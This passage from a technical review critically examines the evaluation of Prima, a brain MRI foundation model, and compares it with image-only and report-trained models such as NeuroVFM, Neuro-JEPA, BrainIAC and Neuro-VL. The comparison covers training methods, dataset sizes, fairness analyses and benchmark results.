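Lyu and colleagues also followed three patients over time. In one of them, surgeons drained a brain abscess and the patient took antibiotics. Prima's output for "brain abscess" fell from 5.44 to 0.50, which the group describes as a more than tenfold decrease. These numbers are logits, the classifier's outputs before conversion to scores between 0 and 1, and dividing one logit by another has no clear meaning. Because of the way the group weighted the training loss, an ideal classifier's logit *z* would have a simple interpretation:

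$$e^{z} = \frac{\text{the patient's odds of having the disease}}{\text{the average odds in the training data}}$$

On that reading, the patient's odds of having an abscess fell from about 230 times the average to 1.6 times, much more than a tenfold drop. The scores in the other two cases, a low-grade glioma that became malignant and a blocked shunt, also changed in the expected direction. But the group chose all three cases as illustrations, so they don't show how reliably Prima's scores follow a disease.

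### Performance across groups of patients

Prima's AUROC was similar across the groups the researchers examined:

| Patients grouped by | Range of average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sex | 91% for both |
| Race (African American, Asian, Caucasian) | 90–91% |
| Region | 90–91% |
| Insurance | 91% for all three types |
| Scanner manufacturer | 90–92% |

Lyu and colleagues also compared true positive rates, since a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. They repeatedly drew 200 patients from a group and 200 with matching diagnoses from the whole test population. The difference was statistically significant only for patients aged 34 to 61, which they suggest may reflect a wider variety of diagnoses at those ages. They treated differences of less than ten percentage points as clinically unimportant. This standard is lenient, because a model could find 89% of cases in the whole population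 and 80% in one group and still meet it.

The labels also limit what this analysis can detect. If radiologists missed a disease more often in one group of patients, their reports would omit it and the missed cases would count as healthy. Prima could then miss the same cases without lowering its true positive rate.

In the preprint's abstract, the group wrote that Prima "can help mitigate" unequal waiting times for reports. They kept the claim of fairness in the journal abstract but dropped the one about waiting times. The change is reasonable, because equal accuracy in rural and urban patients doesn't shorten waits, and the group didn't measure waiting times with Prima in use.

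### Known failures

The group published four examples of Prima's errors. In one, Prima missed the vestibular schwannoma on a rare inner-ear sequence, and in another it struggled to find the dark blood on a T2* image. In a third, it recognized a Rathke's cleft cyst, a benign cyst near the pituitary gland, on an ordinary whole-brain scan but not on a close-up of the pituitary.

The fourth patient had a severe head injury, with several hemorrhages and areas of stroke damage. Prima located the stroke damage poorly on a series that alternated diffusion images with maps calculated from them. Both kinds of image cover the same positions in the head, but a fresh stroke is bright on the diffusion images and dark on the maps. Lyu and colleagues add that the patient's many injuries made the task harder.

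The weakness with dark blood may be the most serious. Prima can still diagnose a large hemorrhage if it is visible on other sequences, but radiologists use T2* and susceptibility-weighted images, where Prima is weakest, to find bleeds too small to see on the others. The group gives examples of Prima's errors but doesn't report how often each kind happens.

### Patients who had been scanned before

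The group split the training and test studies by date rather than by patient. A patient with a brain tumor could have five scans from before June 2023 in UM-220K and a sixth from the test year. The group didn't report in the preprint how many test patients had earlier scans in the training data.

Patients whose earlier scans were used in training could make the test easier. The skull, surgical scars and often the disease itself change little between scans, so a new scan would probably have an embedding similar to those of the earlier ones. Because Prima had already learned to link the earlier scans with the patients' findings, its predictions could partly reflect those findings rather than signs of disease in the new scan.

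The same overlap could affect the group's nearest-neighbor analysis, because some of the training studies matched to Dandy-Walker patients may have been earlier scans of those patients.

The AUROC for a diagnosis is an average over the positive cases, so patients with earlier scans in the training data could raise it. If 40% of the patients with a disease had such scans, and the AUROC for these patients was 96%, an overall AUROC of 92% would mean that the AUROC for the other 60% was 89.3%.

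Hospitals routinely see returning patients, so including them in the test gives a realistic estimate of how Prima might perform at Michigan. The estimate is less reliable for a hospital whose patients were not in Prima's training data. The group could check how much this matters by reporting results separately for people with no earlier scan. For Neuro-VL, Hollon's laboratory used a cutoff date and also kept each patient's studies together in either the training or the test data. It also tested that model on 24 public datasets from 21 countries.

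### Prima and radiologists

The test can't show whether Prima is as good as a radiologist. The correct answers came from radiologists' reports, so the radiologists who wrote them would get nearly perfect scores by definition. If Prima detected a tumor that the radiologist had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

Prima's 92.0% can't be compared directly with the accuracy of more than 94% reported for expert neuroradiologists, because the two figures measure different things. A fair comparison would need Prima and several radiologists to read the same scans, with the correct diagnosis established independently, such as by biopsy or by following the patients. Since Hollon describes Prima as a "co-pilot", it would also be useful to know whether radiologists do better with it than without it.

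Lyu and colleagues write that they aimed to show only that Prima has a foundation of medical knowledge. They refer to a certification pathway for medical AI that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed in 2025, which resembles the stages of a doctor's training and begins with standardized tests of basic competence. The group says its study addresses "only this initial stage". Fromson's announcement also describes the research as in its "initial stage of evaluation".

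Currents, in an article for neurocritical care clinicians, also warns that differences in protocols, image quality and scanner manufacturers could make Prima less consistent, and that rare or atypical diseases could limit its performance. The Michigan results partly answer the concern about manufacturers, since the AUROC varied by only two points among Siemens, Philips and GE machines. Prima also did well on some rare diseases, including developmental disorders. But all those scans came from one health system, and Prima's published failures support the concern about unfamiliar protocols.

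According to the article, Prima doesn't automatically compare a study with earlier ones. The one-year test didn't measure how well Prima could follow a known tumor.

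## Other ways of training brain imaging models

Prima combines a large hospital archive, radiology reports and a two-level transformer. Lyu and colleagues varied the architecture and the amount of data but never trained Prima without reports, so their experiments can't show how much the reports contribute. Models built differently give some indirect evidence. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 86 of them. The table shows the six most useful for this comparison.

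| Model | Training data | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
| UniBrain (2023) | 24,770 pairs of MRI scans and reports | Images and reports |
| Prima | 221,147 MRI studies | Images and reports |
| NeuroVFM | 566,915 MRI and CT studies | Images |
| BrainIAC | 48,965 MRI scans | Images |
| Neuro-JEPA | 428,647 MRI studies | Images |
| Neuro-VL | Nearly 1 million MRI and CT studies | Images and reports |

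UniBrain's developers used reports from routine care to train a brain MRI model before Prima, matching them with scans at more than one level of detail. The Michigan group mainly added scale, as UM-220K contains about nine times as many pairs of scans and reports.

### How NeuroVFM learns without reports

NeuroVFM comes from the same laboratory as Prima and uses largely the same archive, but its main training used only images. Kondepudi and colleagues call the method Vol-JEPA, for volumetric joint-embedding predictive architecture. It hides most of a scan and trains the model to predict the hidden part, much as NYUTron learned by predicting missing words. The model predicts the embeddings that a second network produces for the hidden voxels, rather than the voxels themselves.

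For each MRI sequence or CT volume, the training works as follows:

1. The program removes the air around the head and divides the rest into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 4 slices. Each patch has a quarter as many voxels as one of Prima's blocks.
2. It hides most of the patches. In half the examples it hides several large regions, and in the other half it keeps one small region and hides everything else. In a typical MRI sequence, 19% of the patches stay visible.
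3. A transformer called the student encodes the visible patches.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, receives the student's output and the positions of the hidden patches. It produces an embedding for each of them.
5. A second transformer, the teacher, encodes the whole scan, including the hidden patches.
6. The program adjusts the student and the predictor to bring the predicted embeddings closer to the teacher's.

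In slightly simplified notation, the loss is:

$$L = \big\lVert P(\Delta, E_s(x)) - \mathrm{sg}[E_t(y)] \big\rVert_{\text{smooth L1}}$$

Here *x* is the visible part, *y* is the hidden part, *E<sub>s</sub>* and *E<sub>t</sub>* are the student and the teacher, *P* is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. As in the VQ-VAE, "sg" means stop-gradient. In its usual form, smooth L1 turns a difference *d* into *d*²/2 if |*d*| is smaller than 1 and into |*d*| − 1/2 otherwise. A difference of 3 therefore counts as 2.5 instead of the 4.5 that *d*²/2 would give, which keeps a few bad predictions from dominating the training.

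The teacher has the same design as the student, but its parameters are a moving average of the student's:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$$

If *m* were 0.999, each step would move the teacher a thousandth of the way toward the student. If both networks gave every patch the same embedding, the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. In practice, the slowly changing teacher and the stop-gradient usually prevent this.

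Predicting embeddings has an advantage over predicting voxels because much of the fine texture in an MRI image is noise that no model could predict. Kondepudi's group tested this by comparing Vol-JEPA, which predicts embeddings, with two other image-only methods trained on the same archive with a similar amount of computation. One reconstructed hidden voxels, and the other learned from two-dimensional slices. Vol-JEPA had the highest average AUROC for both MRI and CT. This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the field because all three methods used the same scans and the same diagnostic test.

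The method may also be worse at training a model to represent small, isolated lesions than large ones. A large tumor extends across many patches, so the visible part often gives clues to the hidden part. In one example, the model received three slices of a FLAIR scan, and its predictions for the rest recovered the extent of the tumor. A tiny metastasis in a hidden region may leave no trace elsewhere, which would make it nearly impossible to predict.

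### How much more data NeuroVFM had

NeuroVFM's dataset is larger than Prima's mostly because it includes CT scans. Their reported sizes, 5.24 million volumes for NeuroVFM and 221,147 studies for Prima, are in different units and can't be compared directly.

| | Prima | NeuroVFM |
|---|---|---|
| MRI studies | 221,147 | 275,981 |
| MRI sequences | 5.6 million | 3.6 million |
| CT studies | None | 290,934 |
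| CT volumes | None | 1.6 million |
| GPU-hours for the main training run | About 9,600 | Under 1,000 |

NeuroVFM had about 25% more MRI studies than Prima but fewer MRI sequences. The difference in studies is close to the 56,502 that Prima's developers removed for lack of a report. Kondepudi and colleagues removed corrupted files and non-image entries, but it is unclear whether that explains the lower sequence count or whether the two groups counted sequences differently.

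The group used the same type of GPU for both models, so NeuroVFM's main training would take about five days on the kind of computer that trained Prima in 50 days. Leaving out the reports doesn't fully explain the difference, because the original HLIP, which Zhao and colleagues trained on reports, took only about a day.

NeuroVFM needs no separate compression network, but the group again converted the scans to slices 4 millimeters thick, so it still loses resolution at that step, as Prima does.

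### Diagnosis with and without reports

On scans from Prima's test year, NeuroVFM averaged 92.7% AUROC over 82 CT diagnoses and 92.5% for MRI. NeuroVFM received no clinical histories, so the fairest comparison is with the 90.1% Prima scored from scans alone, 2.4 points below NeuroVFM's MRI score.

Kondepudi and colleagues didn't include Prima among their baselines, so this isn't a direct comparison. The lists of diagnoses differ, and a newer language model extracted the labels. The classifiers also work differently. Prima's receives one embedding for the whole study, while NeuroVFM's can draw on every patch. In the version that the group describes in detail, the score for diagnosis *c* is:

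$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ic}\, s_{ic}$$

Here *s<sub>ic</sub>* is the evidence for the diagnosis in patch *i*, and *α<sub>ic</sub>* is the weight the classifier gives that patch. The weights add up to 1. A study can have more than 20,000 patches, so in a plain average, a lesion that fills one patch would barely affect the score. With learned weights, that patch could supply half the score. Some of NeuroVFM's lead may come from this classifier rather than from how the model learned to represent scans.

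The comparison with HLIP is the better test of training on reports against training on images. The group trained HLIP on 444,188 MRI and CT studies from the same archive, each with its report. They then froze HLIP and NeuroVFM and gave both the same kind of classifier. NeuroVFM had the higher average AUROC for both MRI and CT.

A model may learn to represent brain scans at least as well from images alone as from images with reports, if it later has plenty of labeled studies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because NeuroVFM also had about 122,000 studies without reports that HLIP couldn't use. Training NeuroVFM on HLIP's 444,188 studies would separate the effect of the method from that of the extra scans.

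The differences are also small, with the four models' averages at most about four points apart. The baselines included BiomedCLIP and DINOv3, which was trained on 1.7 billion ordinary pictures. As in Prima's test, hundreds of thousands of labeled studies evidently made up for much of what the general models lacked beforehand.

The group also measured how the number of labeled cases affects F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For NeuroVFM, Kondepudi and colleagues fitted this line:

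$$F_1 = 0.267 + 0.120\,\log_{10}(n)$$

Here *n* is the number of positive training cases. A disease with 335 cases, such as Dandy-Walker malformation in UM-220K, would have an expected F1 of about 0.57. Ten times as many cases would raise it to 0.69.

The three other models needed between 1.07 and 1.62 times as many positive cases to match NeuroVFM on MRI. Based on the slope of the line above, even the largest of these ratios corresponds to a difference of only about 0.025 in F1. The confidence interval for the smallest ratio ran from 0.70 to 1.63, so at least one of the three models may need no more positive cases than NeuroVFM.

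### NeuroVFM against GPT-5

NeuroVFM produces embeddings, not text. To write findings, the group connected it to Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, and trained the combination on condensed radiology reports. The system compared with GPT-5 therefore learned from reports, although the image network was trained without them.

Experts selected 300 MRI and CT studies, with 100 each of unremarkable, routine and urgent cases. Each system listed its findings, and a language model then used that list and the reason for the scan to assign the urgency. The table shows the share of each group that was classified correctly.

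| True category | NeuroVFM system | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable | 97% | 89% | 76% |
| Routine | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| Urgent | 93% | 76% | 68% |
| Average | 80.3% | 69.3% | 60.0% |

NeuroVFM's lead was largest on urgent cases, but all three systems did badly on routine ones. With the NeuroVFM system, 37 of the 100 routine studies were rated "unremarkable", so it often failed to report real but non-urgent abnormalities.

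Three specialists compared findings written by NeuroVFM and GPT-5 without knowing which system had written which. They preferred NeuroVFM's more than twice as often as GPT-5's. NeuroVFM's error rate for key findings was about 10%, compared with 20% for GPT-5. The specialists were co-authors on the paper, so the blinding was important, but outside reviewers would have made the result stronger.

GPT-5 also had disadvantages. The group gave it every other slice at reduced resolution, from at most 15 sequences, because it can't process whole volumes. Claude received only four sequences. NeuroVFM's language model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of Michigan reports condensed to the same kind of list. The test supports using local data for this task but doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done with similar training.

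The journal version adds a trial in the hospital's live workflow. According to AZoLifeSciences, the NeuroVFM system sorted more than 1,100 scans into urgent and non-urgent over one week with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for a system based on GPT-5. NeuroVFM missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one, or about one in seven. This miss rate is more informative than the accuracy because, if accuracy is the share of correct decisions, a system that labeled every scan non-urgent would have scored about 86% while missing all 155 patients.

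This trial went further than Prima's test, which the group ran on stored records. But it lasted only a week, and AZoLifeSciences doesn't report whether patients received care sooner.

NeuroVFM scored lower than GPT-5.4 in Hollon's Neuro-VL paper, but this may be due more to narrow training than to the quality of its image network. The paper's benchmark includes many kinds of question, and the original NeuroVFM system had learned to follow only one fixed instruction, which was to list the key findings.

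### Smaller and more selective datasets

"A foundation model for generalized brain MRI analysis", published in *Nature Neuroscience*, describes BrainIAC, a model from the Boston health system Mass General Brigham. BrainIAC learned from 48,965 scans, less than 1% as many sequences as Prima, using contrastive learning without text. This method typically trains a network to give two altered copies of a scan similar embeddings, and to move other scans' embeddings further away. Prima's patient discrimination objective applies the same principle to different sequences from one study.

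The researchers then adapted BrainIAC to estimate brain age, predict dementia risk, identify mutations in tumors and forecast the survival of patients with brain cancer. DOTmed reports that it matched or outperformed more specialized systems, especially when labeled data were scarce. This fits the view of Benjamin Kann, the paper's corresponding author, that small datasets and single-purpose models are the field's main constraints (Radiology Business, *New AI foundation model offers wide adaptability across neuroradiology*).

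BrainIAC's results show that pretraining can be useful without reports or millions of sequences. It is hard to compare BrainIAC with Prima because their tasks hardly overlap. BrainIAC's tasks include predicting survival and tumor mutations, which aren't among Prima's 52 diagnoses, and they don't cover the mix of diseases in a hospital's weekly workload.

Neuro-JEPA allows a closer look at scale. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, trained it at New York University with the same general method as NeuroVFM. They used 1.55 million sequences and were more selective, keeping only T1, T2 and FLAIR images. They also made three changes to the method:

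- They hid regions of several different sizes, to control how hard the prediction was.
- They used a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. It has 122 million parameters but uses 86 million at a time, the same number as NeuroVFM.
- They reduced the influence of the background on the loss, so that the model concentrated on brain tissue.

Neuro-JEPA outperformed NeuroVFM and BrainIAC on average in every group of tests, though it was trained on less than a third as many scans as NeuroVFM. Huang and colleagues conclude that the training method is decisive, not the amount of data alone. More data also helped in their experiments, where performance rose steadily as they increased the training set from 10% to 30% to 100% of its full size.

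Two features of the comparison favored Neuro-JEPA. The group adjusted all the parameters of the other models for each task, but not those of NeuroVFM, and some of the largest gains came at the group's own university hospitals. Massachusetts General Hospital provides a more neutral test of these two models, and the researchers describe their lead over NeuroVFM there as "more modest".

Brain age scores can vary widely with the test procedure. On a public dataset called OpenBHB, Huang and colleagues reported an average error of 2.78 years for Neuro-JEPA and 4.36 years for NeuroVFM. But Kondepudi and colleagues had reported an error of 2.81 years for NeuroVFM on the same dataset. The groups adapted the model differently and may have tested it on different people. In Kondepudi's test, NeuroVFM also came second to BiomedCLIP, which learned from pictures and captions in medical articles. Since one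 model's score can change this much between laboratories, small differences between separately published scores don't show which model is better.

### A small convolutional network at FOMO25

A convolutional network won FOMO25, a 2025 competition for brain MRI foundation models, beating transformers about ten times its size. The winning team describes it in *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges*. The tasks were to detect strokes, outline meningiomas and estimate age. Because all the entries were tested on the same tasks, the contest allows a better comparison of architectures than scores from separate papers do, although the teams also prepared and trained their models differently.

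Huang's group found something similar when they trained a convolutional network from scratch for each task on public datasets. Neuro-JEPA was the only foundation model in the study that did better on average. So a hospital with enough labels for a narrow task may gain nothing from a large pretrained transformer.

Prima scores 52 diagnoses at once from any number of sequences, which none of the FOMO25 tasks required. A FOMO25 entrant's network, retrained on UM-220K with the study transformer on top, would be a fairer comparison for Prima than the small convolutional networks in its ablations.

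### The case for reports and the case for images

A model learns from radiology reports which differences between scans matter to doctors. An image-only objective rewards learning any feature that helps predict the hidden patches, including the shape of the skull. The CLIP objective favors features that help identify the findings a radiologist listed.

Training on reports also connects images to words from the start, which made Prima's zero-shot diagnoses possible. NeuroVFM's image network can't make zero-shot diagnoses, because its embeddings have no link to text until someone trains a classifier or a language model on them. For a disease with only a few known cases, that link could be more useful than a slightly better embedding.

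Learning from images alone avoids several of Prima's difficulties. A model trained this way can use scans that have no report, which make up more than a fifth of NeuroVFM's studies. It doesn't need to distinguish between patients' reports, so thousands of nearly identical normal reports are not a problem. Each sequence is a training example, whereas Prima has one report for about 25 sequences.

Image-only training may also produce more flexible representations. Kondepudi and colleagues trained classifiers for seven findings on MRI and applied them to CT without further training, then did the reverse. In both directions, the AUROC stayed within five points of that of a classifier trained on the type of scan being tested. The test didn't include HLIP, so it is unclear whether a report-trained model could do the same.

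The strongest argument for training on images alone is that the model could learn signs of disease that radiologists don't write down. Current tests can't confirm this, because the correct answers in NeuroVFM's one-year test, like those in Prima's, came from the radiologists' reports.

Hollon's group returned to using reports for Neuro-VL, training its image network to match scans both with individual findings and with summaries of whole reports. This may reduce a weakness of Prima's training, in which a minor finding could get lost in the embedding of a long list of findings. Neuro-VL's image network outperformed HLIP on three public zero-shot benchmarks, and the complete model outperformed NeuroVFM on all 17 groups of tasks.

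The reports can't be credited with that whole win. Neuro-VL also had nearly twice as many studies as NeuroVFM, and its language model had trained on 740,000 examples of questions and answers about scans. To isolate the effect of the reports, the group could put NeuroVFM's image network into Neuro-VL, retrain it on the same million studies and leave everything else unchanged.

For now, whether to train with text seems to depend on the task. Training on images alone works at least as well when the goal is a fixed list of diagnoses and labels are plentiful. A model that has to answer questions or recognize a disease from its name needs text at some stage, but it is still unclear whether that text should be used to train the image network.

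### Tests by other laboratories

Outside researchers can download NeuroVFM's parameters for non-commercial use, and several groups have done so. Huang's comparison is one example. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026) reports that the organizers of CoRe-BT, a brain tumor dataset, used the model to produce the MRI embeddings they supplied. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) examines how image defects affect the embeddings of several models, including NeuroVFM.

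Independent evidence on Prima is much harder to find. Huang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, and even its own laboratory used other baselines for NeuroVFM and Neuro-VL. The closest thing to an outside test is in the HLIP experiments, which used a retrained version of Prima. However, Zhao and Lyu worked on both models, and retraining tests Prima's method rather than its published parameters. Another hospital could learn more by running the published model on scans of its own patients, including healthy ones, and comparing the results with NeuroVFM's on the same scans.
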